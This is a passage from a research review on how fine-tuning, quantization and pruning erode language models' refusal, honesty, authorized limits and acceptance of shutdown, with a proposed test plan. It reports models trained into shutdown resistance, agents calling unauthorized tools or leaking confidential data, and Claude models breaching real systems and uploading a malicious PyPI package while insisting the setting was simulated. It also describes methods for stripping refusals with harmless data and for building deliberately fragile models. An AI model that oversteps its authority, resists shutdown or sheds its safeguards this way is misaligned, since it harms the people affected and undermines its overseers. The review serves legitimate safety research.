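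Newer models can lose far more of their trained refusal. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on only 100 examples from Alpaca and tested them on the same harmful requests. Llama's compliance rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and Qwen's rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. But the researchers' fine-tuning was also much rougher. Llama's accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, a loss of nearly a third of its accuracy above guessing, so its owner would probably have noticed a problem. Qwen's accuracy fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%, which is easier to miss.

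The result also depends on the training method. With LoRA, a popular technique that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, the same 100 examples left compliance at 2.4% in Llama and 4.5% in Qwen, slightly lower than before. After 5,000 examples, compliance was 44.8% in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. LoRA isn't reliably safe even with innocuous data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two models refused substantially less often after LoRA training on school maths problems, though the drop was smaller than after training on harmful data.

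Unusual examples that push the weights against refusal can make the loss of refusal worse, but they aren't necessary for it. Guo and colleagues tested the proposal that a few such examples cause the loss by training on the 100 harmless examples that conflicted least with refusal, chosen with two published ranking methods. Compliance still reached 53% to 71% in three versions of Llama.

### Refusal in the first few tokens

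A simpler explanation is that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls this shallow safety alignment. The chat version of Llama-2-7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests. When the researchers made the base model, which had no safety training, begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had learned from ordinary writing that a reply that opens with a refusal usually continues as one.

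The probability of a whole harmful reply is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose these are 0.5 and 0.8 in a base model, so that it complies 40% of the time. Safety training could cut the first probability to 0.001 and leave the second unchanged, and the model would then comply 0.08% of the time. If later training on helpful answers raised the first probability to 0.3, compliance would rise to 24%, with the second probability still at 0.8.

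Qi and colleagues found that the token probabilities of base and chat models along harmful replies differed most over the first few tokens. They attribute this to the training data, since people who write example refusals don't start with half a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what would follow one. Similarly, the forester in the HOT model builds few firebreaks where sparks rarely land.

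Their best evidence is an experiment that restrained changes to the first five tokens during fine-tuning and left later tokens much freer. After ordinary training to summarize dialogues, Llama-2's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the restraint it rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good (scoring 50.1 instead of 51.7). After training to write database queries, compliance was 15.4% without the restraint and 3.2% with it, again with little loss in performance. A chat version of Gemma lost almost no refusals even without the restraint, so shallow refusal doesn't always lead to a large loss.

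How shallow refusal is also depends on how developers train it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference optimization with a version that presents the examples in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply.

### What survives the loss

A model that no longer refuses may still recognize harm. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), the internal signs of this recognition become clearer as a harmful reply gets longer. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning audio language models on harmless data suppressed refusal but preserved their ability to detect harm.

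Guo and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning leaves the recognition of harm intact and disturbs only the late layers that turn it into a refusal. They gave one version of Llama extra safety training on 256 examples and another on about 10,000, then fine-tuned both on 100 harmless examples. Making the replies begin with "I'm sorry" cut compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% in the first version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the second. They reason that a fixed phrase contains no knowledge about safety, so that knowledge must still have been in the model. But a similar phrase worked on base models that had never had safety training, so this recovery doesn't show that anything from post-training survived.

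Another of their experiments is weaker evidence than it looks. They copied the last layer's activations from the model that refused into the one that had stopped refusing, and recovered 96.9% of the difference in how strongly the two favoured a refusal. Only the final conversion into token probabilities comes after that layer, so nearly complete recovery was almost guaranteed. Their readings of earlier layers are better evidence. After harmless fine-tuning, the signal for refusal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliance appeared earlier and grew larger.

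### Models as springs

Shallow alignment describes where refusal is weak, and *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) offers a reason why further training should undo post-training in particular. The argument starts from the fact that a language model can compress text. A token that the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/16 takes four. Training that makes a text more probable therefore makes its compressed file smaller.

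A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. If it has to compress a huge dataset and a tiny one together, the total compressed size is smallest when most of the model's capacity goes to the huge one. Ji and colleagues derive that adding a little new data worsens compression of both the pretraining and post-training data, at rates inversely proportional to the size of each dataset. If the pretraining dataset were 1,000 times larger than the post-training one, the post-trained behaviour would deteriorate about 1,000 times as fast as the pretrained behaviour. They call this effect elasticity, comparing it to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

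This resembles the fixed budget in HOT, except that the limited resource is capacity rather than money for protection. However, the derivation assumes the model learns all three datasets at once, whereas real training takes them in sequence, which should favour the last one. The derivation also assumes that the frequencies of different replies follow a power law, which is the paper's main stated theoretical limitation. The argument applies beyond safety, since any behaviour learned from equally little data should be equally easy to lose.

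In the main experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples were safer at first but less safe after the unsafe training. Safety fell quickly and then levelled off. The same thing happened when they trained the models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

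The initial drop was faster in larger models among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights. It was also faster in versions of the small model TinyLlama that had been pretrained on more tokens (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion). Larger Qwen models tolerate more random noise in their weights, so size apparently protects against random changes but not against training in the opposite direction.

These experiments don't establish that the models were returning to their pretrained behaviour. Training on unsafe replies teaches a model to give unsafe replies, and larger models may learn this faster. Training on harmless data would be a better test because such data contains no unsafe replies to copy.

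### Loss that grows with the fourth power

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that training can start out at right angles to the directions in weight space that refusal is sensitive to and still curve into them. Without this curving, if refusal is sensitive to only a few directions among billions, training on maths should almost never move the weights far along any of them. (The lead author, Max Springer, is not the Springer who studied long pretraining.)

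Further training can move a model in a sensitive direction much as a steadily bending road carries a car toward a cliff edge. The car starts out parallel to the edge, and its sideways distance from that original line grows with the square of the time. For small movements, the damage to refusal grows with the square of the distance moved in the sensitive direction, so it grows with the fourth power of training time.

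More exactly, let the loss be the average fall in the log-probability of the correct safe replies. Let γ be the strength of the bend toward the sensitive directions, weighted by how sensitive they are. If training starts exactly at right angles to them, then after t steps the loss is at least about

γ²t⁴ / 8

Doubling t multiplies this loss by 2⁴, or 16. With γ = 0.001, the loss is 0.00125 after 10 steps, 0.02 after 20 and 0.32 after 40. A loss of 0.32 makes a typical safe reply about 27% less probable, while a loss of 0.00125 would be almost impossible to notice. The formula gives 5.12 after 80 steps, but its approximations may well have failed by then. If training moves along a sensitive direction from the start, the distance grows in proportion to t, so doubling t multiplies the loss by only four.

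The result depends on several assumptions:

- The chat model's safe behaviour is already optimal. The paper says that a weaker condition would also do.
- Sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions.
- The first steps are nearly at right angles to those directions.
- The path bends toward them, so γ is greater than zero.
- Training is smooth and still in its early phase.

Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety under these conditions "structurally inevitable". But the theorem assumes the bend, so it doesn't show that real fine-tuning has it, and they found that measuring it would take too much computation. Their experiments confirm that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. When they trained all the weights, the overlap between the total weight change and those directions was mostly larger for the datasets that did more damage, but it didn't predict the damage from LoRA.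 They measured safety only before and after training, so they didn't test the fourth power itself.

Their results also include cases where fine-tuning did not make a model more harmful. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the chat version of Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or maths problems.

Guo and colleagues measured a similar sensitivity and found that extra safety training reduced it by a factor of about 100 in most layers. Harmless fine-tuning then raised it again in the last layers. In the final layer it rose by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for a model trained on science questions. They conclude that safety training flattens refusal and harmless fine-tuning sharpens it again near the output.

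The later rise in this measure might be a result of losing refusals rather than the reason for it, because the measure depends on how well the model predicts the refusals. For a single token with probability p, it is proportional to (1 − p)². If training raises p from 0.5 to 0.95, (1 − p)² falls from 0.25 to 0.0025, also a factor of 100. Guo and colleagues took their test examples from the safety training data, so the model had learned to predict those refusals.

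### Why repetitive refusals are easier to lose

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) tracks the probability of a good reply from one training step to the next. It splits the change into a driving force, which depends on the new data, and a rebound force, which depends only on the model's current replies and usually pushes against whatever the model was trained to do before.

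The rebound arises because each step raises the probability of the new examples and must lower the probability of other replies, particularly the most probable ones. In the simplest case, with replies one token long and no similarity between tokens, the rebound force is

−S × A + (1 − S) × B

Here S is the probability of a good reply. A is the sum of the squared shares of the different good replies, and B is the same sum for bad ones. A is 1 if the model has only one way of refusing and 0.1 if it uses ten equally often. If S = 0.9 and B = 0.1, the force with one way of refusing is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. With ten, it is −0.08, about eleven times weaker.

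To test this, Huang and colleagues trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to refuse, each on one of four sets of replies. The first set repeated a single sentence, the second used ten stock sentences, the third contained varied replies from another model, and the fourth contained those replies rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on more varied replies were safer initially. When compared from the same starting level of safety, they also lost safety more slowly during later training, including training on harmless instructions.

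This is some of the most direct evidence on whether better behaviour has to be more fragile. The training that produced more refusal also made it last longer, so at least some of the fragility came from repetitive data rather than from refusing well. The varied replies probably also differed in length and content, so variety may not be the only cause.

The theory covers supervised fine-tuning on limited data and assumes that the way training on one example affects others stays roughly constant. Huang and colleagues couldn't measure the two forces in a full-sized model, so they tested only whether safety rose and fell as predicted.

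### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a chat model to write insecure code also made it behave badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They named this emergent misalignment. Later experiments produced similar effects with bad advice on a single subject. Springer and colleagues trained all the weights of two small chat models on various datasets, then gave them 520 harmful requests and rated the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5:

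| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| General instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| Maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Openly harmful replies | 3.98 | 4.51 |

Training Llama on bad medical advice increased harmful replies far more than training it on harmless data, even though most of the harmful requests had nothing to do with medicine. In Qwen, training on maths problems increased harmful replies almost as much as training on bad advice. A test that only counts harmful replies therefore can't always distinguish emergent misalignment from an ordinary loss of refusal.

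The breadth of emergent misalignment is evidence that different kinds of bad behaviour share some internal cause. Springer and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues that traces the effect to "persona" features, patterns of activation that correspond to a type of character. Orgad and colleagues similarly found that weights involved in one type of harm also matter for others. But a persona, like a refusal direction, could be spread over many neurons and layers, so emergent misalignment supports a common control without showing that post-training concentrates computation.

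Bad behaviour acquired in this way is also easy to lose. When Huang and colleagues trained models on bad advice and then on good advice, misaligned replies became rare again within a few steps. In one example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), harmless retraining was less effective, lowering a misalignment score only from 95 to 55. The rapid recovery in Huang and colleagues' models suggests that safety training is fragile partly because it comes late and is brief, as the training on bad advice was.

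### Is refusal lost faster than other skills?

Refusal may be fragile only because models learn it late, in which case they should lose other late-learned skills as easily. Guo and colleagues addressed this by training chat models on science questions or news articles and then on the same 100 harmless examples:

| Skill and model | Chat model | After training on the skill | After 100 harmless examples |
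|---|---|---|---|
| Science, Llama-3.1-8B | 92.6 | 90.9 | 77.4 |
| Science, Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1 | 96.1 | 91.4 |
| News, Llama-3.1-8B | 44.6 | 46.2 | 39.8 |
| News, Qwen2.5-7B | 32.1 | 39.4 | 37.9 |

These scores fell by 1.5 to 13.5 points, while compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 56 points. Guo and colleagues conclude that safety is much more fragile than other abilities.

The table doesn't justify that conclusion, because the chat models already had most of these skills before the extra training. The extra training raised scores by at most 7.3 points and lowered one. In three of the four rows, the model finished below its original score, so any gain from the extra training was gone. Only Qwen's knowledge of the news kept most of its gain. Relative to what late training had added, the other skills were not clearly more durable than refusal.

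Knowledge from pretraining does last better. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compared nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair taken from before and after a stage of training. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before and incorrectly afterwards, then subtracted the number expected from guessing. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate (moderate means 10% to 20% of the questions). They also summarize an experiment by Jiang and colleagues in which most of the decline after fine-tuning came from a weaker ability to follow instructions. That ability also comes largely from post-training and has little to do with refusing.

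The closest example of a harmless habit learned late is a trained preference for positive film reviews. Ji and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both found that this preference reversed in much the same way as safety. The later data in those experiments directly opposed the preference. Harmless instructions may also directly oppose refusal, because the assistant does what the user asks in nearly every example, but they don't oppose knowledge of science in this way. So refusal might fall faster than science scores because the new data trains the model to comply, and not because refusal depends on a weaker mechanism.

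To test fairly whether ordinary forgetting explains the loss of refusals, researchers could teach a model an arbitrary habit, such as declining to discuss a harmless topic, with as many examples as the safety training used. If fine-tuning on harmless data then removed the habit and the refusal of harmful requests at the same rate, forgetting would be a sufficient explanation.

### Reversion and hidden variation

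Canalization predicts that a model whose refusals fail will fall back on fluent behaviour from pretraining. The fine-tuned models in the 2023 experiments did write fluent harmful answers, but this is weak evidence for canalization, because any theory in which post-training leaves pretrained abilities in place predicts the same result.

Reversion also differs from hidden variation. Hidden variation would make models that look alike respond differently to the same change, as the fly strains did when Hsp90 was impaired. Elasticity instead predicts that models with different post-training will all drift toward the same pretrained behaviour.

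Huang and colleagues come closer to finding such differences. They gave models safety training of different lengths, then trained each model to be less safe until it scored the same on a safety test as it had at the start. When safety training resumed, the models that had originally received more of it became safe again faster. In one run with Gemma-2-2B, the model with the longest safety training was no safer than the starting model, but it still made each token of the safe replies about 40% more probable. Traces of earlier misaligned training also persisted and made misalignment quicker to bring back.

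These traces resemble hidden variation in that models with the same behaviour respond differently to the same later change. But canalization also involves a buffer that actively holds behaviour steady, and these models lacked one, since safety fell quickly in all of them.

Varying the amount of safety training is a better way to choose between the theories. HOT predicts that more safety training makes refusal easier to lose under unplanned changes, and canalization predicts the opposite. Ji and colleagues found that models given more safety training were less safe after later unsafe training, as HOT predicts. Huang and colleagues found that safety quickly returned to its starting level, however long the safety training had lasted.

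Guo and colleagues tested two models, each with two harmless datasets. In all four comparisons, the version with 256 extra safety examples ended up complying more often than the original chat model. The version with about 10,000 always complied less often than the one with 256, and less often than the original in three of the four. A little extra safety training seemed to make refusal easier to lose, while a lot made it somewhat harder, which neither theory predicts. The larger set probably also contained more varied refusals, which alone would make them last longer, according to Huang and colleagues.

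## What tests of a released model miss, and what follows for safety-critical behaviour

Most of the chat models in these fine-tuning experiments refused more than 90% of harmful requests before further training, but a refusal test did not show how much of this behaviour they would lose. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that even a test with unlimited questions cannot guarantee how a model will behave after an update. Two networks can give identical answers to every possible question and still respond very differently to one further training step.

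### Same answers, different weights

A network with only two weights is enough to show this. It multiplies its input x by w₁ and the result by w₂:

output = w₂ × w₁ × x

One version of the network has weights of 1 and 1, and another has 0.01 and 100. Both pairs multiply to 1, so both versions return every input unchanged.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how strongly the output depends on it. Here the output depends on w₁ with strength w₂, and on w₂ with strength w₁. Suppose that the input is 1, the gradient at the output is 1 and the step size is 0.01. Training then subtracts 0.01 × w₂ from w₁ and 0.01 × w₁ from w₂:

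| | Even weights | Uneven weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before | 1 and 1 | 0.01 and 100 |
| Output before | 1 | 1 |
| Change in w₁ | −0.01 | −1 |
| Change in w₂ | −0.01 | −0.0001 |
| Weights after | 0.99 and 0.99 | −0.99 and 99.9999 |
| Output after | 0.98 | −99 |

The output falls by roughly 0.01 × (w₁² + w₂²). Testing the outputs reveals the product of the weights, which is 1 in both networks, but not the sum of their squares, which is 2 in one and about 10,000 in the other.

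The uneven network is fragile under some changes but not others. If noise adds 0.01 to each weight, its output doubles to 2.00, while the even network's output rises only to 1.02. But if each weight grows by 1% of its own size, both outputs rise to 1.02. So a model that is fragile under further training may not be fragile under quantization, where the errors scale with the size of the weights in each group.

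For larger networks, Bakman and colleagues write the last layer as a product of two matrices, W₂W₁, and replace it with (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁). A and its inverse cancel, so the outputs stay the same. Bakman and colleagues show that someone can choose A so that one training step on given data, even harmless data, produces a chosen forbidden answer. If the layer between the two matrices has h units, a single step can produce up to h − 1 forbidden answers. The researchers conclude that a guarantee therefore requires examining the weights, the update rule or the behaviour after the update.

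### Does ordinary training produce such networks?

The theorem shows only that such networks exist. In the two-weight example, ordinary training would be unlikely to produce the uneven network. Each very small training step changes w₁² and w₂² by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. If both weights start between −1 and 1, that difference stays between −1 and 1, but in the uneven network it is about −10,000. Language models have many more layers and use more complicated training rules, so this example gives a reason to doubt that training them would produce such networks, but doesn't prove that it wouldn't.

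Bakman and colleagues also deliberately built fragile language models and compared them with ordinary ones. The ordinary chat version of Llama-3.2-3B replied safely to 97.5% of one set of harmful requests before a single training step on harmless instructions, and to 97.3% afterwards. In the fragile version, the same step reduced safe replies from 95.4% to 8.5% and accuracy on trivia questions from 54.9% to 6.2%. After one step on maths problems instead, the fragile version still replied safely to 92.3% of the requests, so a test that used only the maths update would have missed the fragility.

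The paper does not claim that standard training commonly produces such extreme cases, and one of its authors considers it unlikely. The fine-tuning experiments do show milder losses over many steps.

The result supports the claim that ordinary tests can miss fragility, but it provides no evidence about whether post-training concentrates computation. Each two-weight network needs both its weights, so computation is no more concentrated in one network than in the other.

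### What researchers have tested

Refusal is only one of the behaviours on which safety depends. Developers also want models to be honest, to stay within the limits that people have authorized, and to accept correction, including being shut down. Published tests of these behaviours on altered models are very uneven:

| Behaviour | Pruning | Quantization | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Several tests | Many tests | Many tests |
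| Honesty | No direct test known | Tests of factual accuracy and of requests to deceive | A few cases |
| Staying within authorized limits | One related test | A few related tests | A few tests |
| Accepting correction | No test known | No test known | A few tests, mostly on small models |

Results on refusal can't fill the gaps. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal works when the harm is in the text a model writes, whereas an action is harmful if the model lacks the authority to take it. The same command to delete a file can be routine or disastrous, depending on who owns the file.

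Even within one model, these behaviours can change by different amounts. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, gave copies of Qwen3-4B several tests of 300 questions each:

| Copy | Harmful requests fulfilled | Deceptive requests fulfilled | Instructions followed | Accuracy on common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 14.7% | 42.7% | 83.3% | 51.5% |
| 8-bit | 13.3% | 47.0% | 80.3% | 50.8% |
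| 4-bit, AWQ | 11.0% | 45.3% | 77.7% | 50.3% |
| 4-bit, ordinary rounding | 19.0% | 53.7% | 82.3% | 51.9% |

The share of harmful requests the model fulfilled rose from 14.7% to 19.0%, which chance could easily explain. The 11-point rise for deceptive requests is harder to attribute to chance because its 95% interval is roughly 3 to 19 points, but it is also the largest of the many changes the standard tests found in this model. A second measurement, on 426 harmful requests, gives clearer evidence that the model refuses less often, with compliance rising from 35.9% to 44.1%. Agnihotri and colleagues attribute the higher starting level to a different judge. Kaya tested the same model with other prompts and smaller rounding groups and found no significant change.

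Agents, models that act through tools such as a web browser, can also become less likely to refuse harmful tasks after training on harmless ones. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) trained models on ordinary web and programming tasks. The models got better at those tasks, but they also completed more harmful tasks and refused fewer.

### Honesty

Most tests of honesty on quantized models measure whether the model retains its factual knowledge. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) asked models to label statements as true or false. On simple statements and their negations, every 4-bit copy's accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the original's. Results varied more on statements joined by "and", where Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 73.7% with AWQ but rose slightly with GPTQ. On negated statements, one 2-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B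 fell from 93.2% to 49.4%, no better than guessing, while another kept 92.0%.

The quantized models also gave many false answers when the prompt described them as dishonest assistants that always lie, though their activations still distinguished true statements from false ones. But a model that lies on request is following an instruction, so this doesn't show that it would deceive someone who expected the truth. The deceptive requests in the Qwen3-4B tests don't show that either, because they measure willingness to help with deception, which is closer to testing refusal.

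Further training on a set of business-skills data made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, according to Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that Anthropic left that part of the training out of the next version, although it had also covered robustness against adversarial agents. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of the new model's safety report, describes the model as more honest but somewhat less resistant to prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model reads. According to the review, leaving out that training probably explains the weaker resistance.

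This looks like the trade in HOT. However, honesty and resistance to adversaries may have conflicted only because of how Anthropic wrote that data, and the model might have learned both from better data.

### Staying within authorized limits

Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, tested agents on customer-service tasks. They counted how often an agent tried to use a tool that was not on its list, nearly always one that only the customer could use. In telephone-company tasks, such attempts rose from 19.5% of Gemma-4-31B's tool calls to 38.3% in its 4-bit copy, while the success rate barely changed, from 66.7% to 65.4%.

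The success rate showed little of the damage because the test allowed ten failed calls per task and the agent usually recovered from its mistakes. When Jang and colleagues counted only successes with at most two failed calls, the gap between the original and the 4-bit copy grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points.

Eight of the ten combinations of model and task type showed no significant rise in errors. Nearly all of Gemma's additional errors involved tools that the original model had also called wrongly, as one would expect if rounding mostly flips decisions that were already close. All these errors were attempts that the software rejected, so they are weak evidence about whether an agent would misuse access it had.

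*Fidelity Is Not Safety* provides the nearest test on pruned models. Each model read written procedures and had to list the exact steps of one. The researchers compressed some copies by keeping only the largest singular values of each weight matrix. One such copy of Mistral-7B had a perplexity 1.07 times the original's but invented about 1.7 more steps per answer than the original. A pruned copy with a higher perplexity, 1.18 times the original's, invented no more steps than the original. An agent that carried out an invented step would exceed its instructions, even if the step wasn't forbidden.

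Further training can also make agents less careful with confidential information. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 1,000 records of tool use and then placed it in a scenario where it could leak such information:

| Training data | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Public tool-use data | 7.3% |
| Harmless records written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
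| Harmless records written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Records with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same records with the harmful actions removed | 24.6% |

Performance on a general-knowledge test did not fall. Results on several standard safety tests worsened by similar amounts after every kind of training, so they would not have shown which version leaked most. The leak rates come from 1,000 runs of one scenario, and the datasets might rank differently in another.

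*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* concludes that training can't make actions safe, because a model's input doesn't include what it is allowed to do, and that developers should check permissions at the point where the model acts. The first claim seems too strong, since a prompt can include the permissions, as the tool lists did for Jang's agents. But there is a good argument for a check outside the model, because the 4-bit agent often called tools that weren't on its list, and the software that rejected those calls worked equally well at every precision.

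### Accepting human correction

There is least evidence on whether altered models accept correction. Ye and colleagues used an automated search to find small sets of ordinary-looking training data, about 150 examples each, that change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. Resistance to shutdown was one of eight behaviours they targeted in Qwen3-1.7B. In a sample of 64 datasets, eight per target, 67% made the model more likely to resist shutdown, though most of those had been selected for another behaviour.

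Ye and colleagues suspect that the training made the model engage with questions about shutdown that it had previously answered with a stock disclaimer. If so, the change is partly the loss of a repetitive reply, much like the loss of a standard refusal. The tests also covered only single replies, so they show what a small model writes about shutdown, not whether it would prevent one. Many of the effects were modest, and some did not recur when the researchers repeated the training.

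Dixit tested actions more directly, using scenarios in which Llama-3.3-70B could undermine its overseers. The model never did so, before or after the training. But with 100 runs per scenario, the test could miss a true rate of up to about 3%. Ruling out a rate of 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure.

No published study seems to compare original and compressed models on this behaviour. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a method for turning any recorded agent run into a test of shutdown. A tester could give an original model and its 4-bit copy the same runs and compare how often each accepts shutdown.

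### When the situation is new

A model can fail in a situation its tests never covered, even if nobody has altered its weights. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described a simulated exercise without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

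In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that they were real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

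Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic's tests before release had never combined mixed signs of whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

In HOT's forest-fire model, these failures correspond to sparks in an unexpected place rather than trees in a firebreak. But gaps in training can cause such failures even in a model that spreads its computation widely. Anthropic did not find a single root cause, and the assessment does not show that concentrated computation was responsible.

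Some evidence also suggests that more training toward safe behaviour need not make such failures worse. Adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced the tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence on a separate test. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so the 30% rate may not carry over to real systems.

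### A test plan for altered models

Testers should start with the copy of the model that people will use, including its numerical format, system prompt and sampling settings. Prasad and Pal (2026) point out in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* that safety evaluations usually treat precision and sampling temperature as fixed details. Developers' reports may not cover the copy people use either. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports evaluations of a "near-final release checkpoint", which may differ from the released model. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists separate reports for updated models, including an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna, but comparable reports on compressed copies are hard to find.

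Standards for testing models are still developing. In early 2026 the US standards institute NIST invited comments on a draft guide to automated evaluations, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. Tech Policy Press' *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* recommends recording the precision and configuration of every model tested, which would take almost no effort.

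Customers who rent a model over the internet often can't see which copy they are using. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the served model's choice of tools with that of a reference copy. Its test accepted two 8-bit copies as equivalent to their originals, but at 4 bits it accepted Qwen2.5-7B and rejected Llama-3.1-8B. A copy that passes chooses tools much as the reference does, but it could still refuse different requests.

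The original and the altered copy should receive the same prompts, and the same judge should score both. Pairing the prompts makes the comparison much more precise. In Kaya's test of Llama-3.2-3B on disguised requests, the fall in compliance had a standard error of about 2.0 points. With separate prompts for each copy, it would have been about 3.4 points, and matching the paired test's precision would have taken three times as many prompts.

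A compressed copy that has lost its refusals is unsafe whatever the cause, so a developer can decide whether to release it without a control of equal size, such as Kaya's shuffled errors. To repair the loss, the developer needs to know whether the particular compression method caused it, which the control helps to show.

Each behaviour needs its own test. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) found that 4-bit quantization reduced trustworthiness by less than 2% in models with more than 1.5 billion weights, but a small average change can hide a large change in one behaviour. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) found that training models to reason more briefly usually weakened at least one aspect of trustworthiness, and which aspect varied by model. For agents, testers should also count failed steps and check how success changes when the test allows fewer failed steps, as Jang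 and colleagues suggest.

The tests should be repeated after every update, even one that doesn't change the weights. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) studied agents that improve their own written instructions for common tasks. The agents used feedback only from harmless tasks, but with the revised instructions they took more unsafe actions when given harmful requests.

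A developer who releases a model's weights can't test every update that later owners will make. Results for a few typical updates would still be useful if they covered different kinds of data, because the deliberately fragile Llama passed after a maths update but failed after one on general instructions. New owners would then have to repeat the tests on their updated models.

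## Whether robustness can be trained in, and at what cost

Nobody can test every change that later owners might make to a released model, so it would help if developers could make its refusals more robust before release. Whether this is possible is also relevant to the third of the four claims, that training a model toward preferred behaviour unavoidably makes it fragile.

Protection against one kind of damage would not refute the claim that optimization trades distributed robustness for hidden fragility. In the three-hazard example from highly optimized tolerance (HOT), a designer can protect well against any one hazard by neglecting the other two. Likewise, a model trained with simulated 4-bit rounding may withstand that rounding but fail more easily after further fine-tuning. The best evidence therefore comes from testing models on kinds of damage they were not trained to withstand.

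### Looking for flat ground

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, pretrained small language models to predict text well both at their current weights and a short distance away. Their main method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), first moves the weights a small step in the direction that raises the prediction error fastest. At that worse point it calculates which change would lower the error, then applies this change to the original weights. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that minimize

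max L(θ + ε), over all changes ε no longer than ρ

where L is the prediction error. Suppose training could end in either of two valleys. The narrow one has an error of 2.00 at the bottom and a curvature of 100, and the wide one has an error of 2.05 and a curvature of 10. Moving a distance d up the side adds half the curvature times d². With d = 0.05, the errors become 2.125 and about 2.06, so SAM favours the wide valley, while ordinary training favours the narrow one. If a later owner moved the weights by 0.1, the errors would be 2.50 and 2.10.

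The effect was large in models with 60 million weights pretrained on 192 billion tokens. Fine-tuning on code raised the ordinary model's error on general text by about 0.5 and the SAM model's by 0.1, although both learned the code equally well. In models with long pretraining, SAM also cut the damage from 4-bit rounding to between a third and a half of that in ordinary models, and reduced the damage from random noise in the weights.

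SAM trains against small steps in the steepest direction, so its protection against these three other kinds of damage is clear evidence of transfer. Watts and colleagues found that SAM models still forgot less when compared with models that had the same error before fine-tuning. They matched the models this way because SAM might simply learn more slowly, and models with less pretraining are sturdier anyway. The SAM models also had lower curvature along the path that fine-tuning took.

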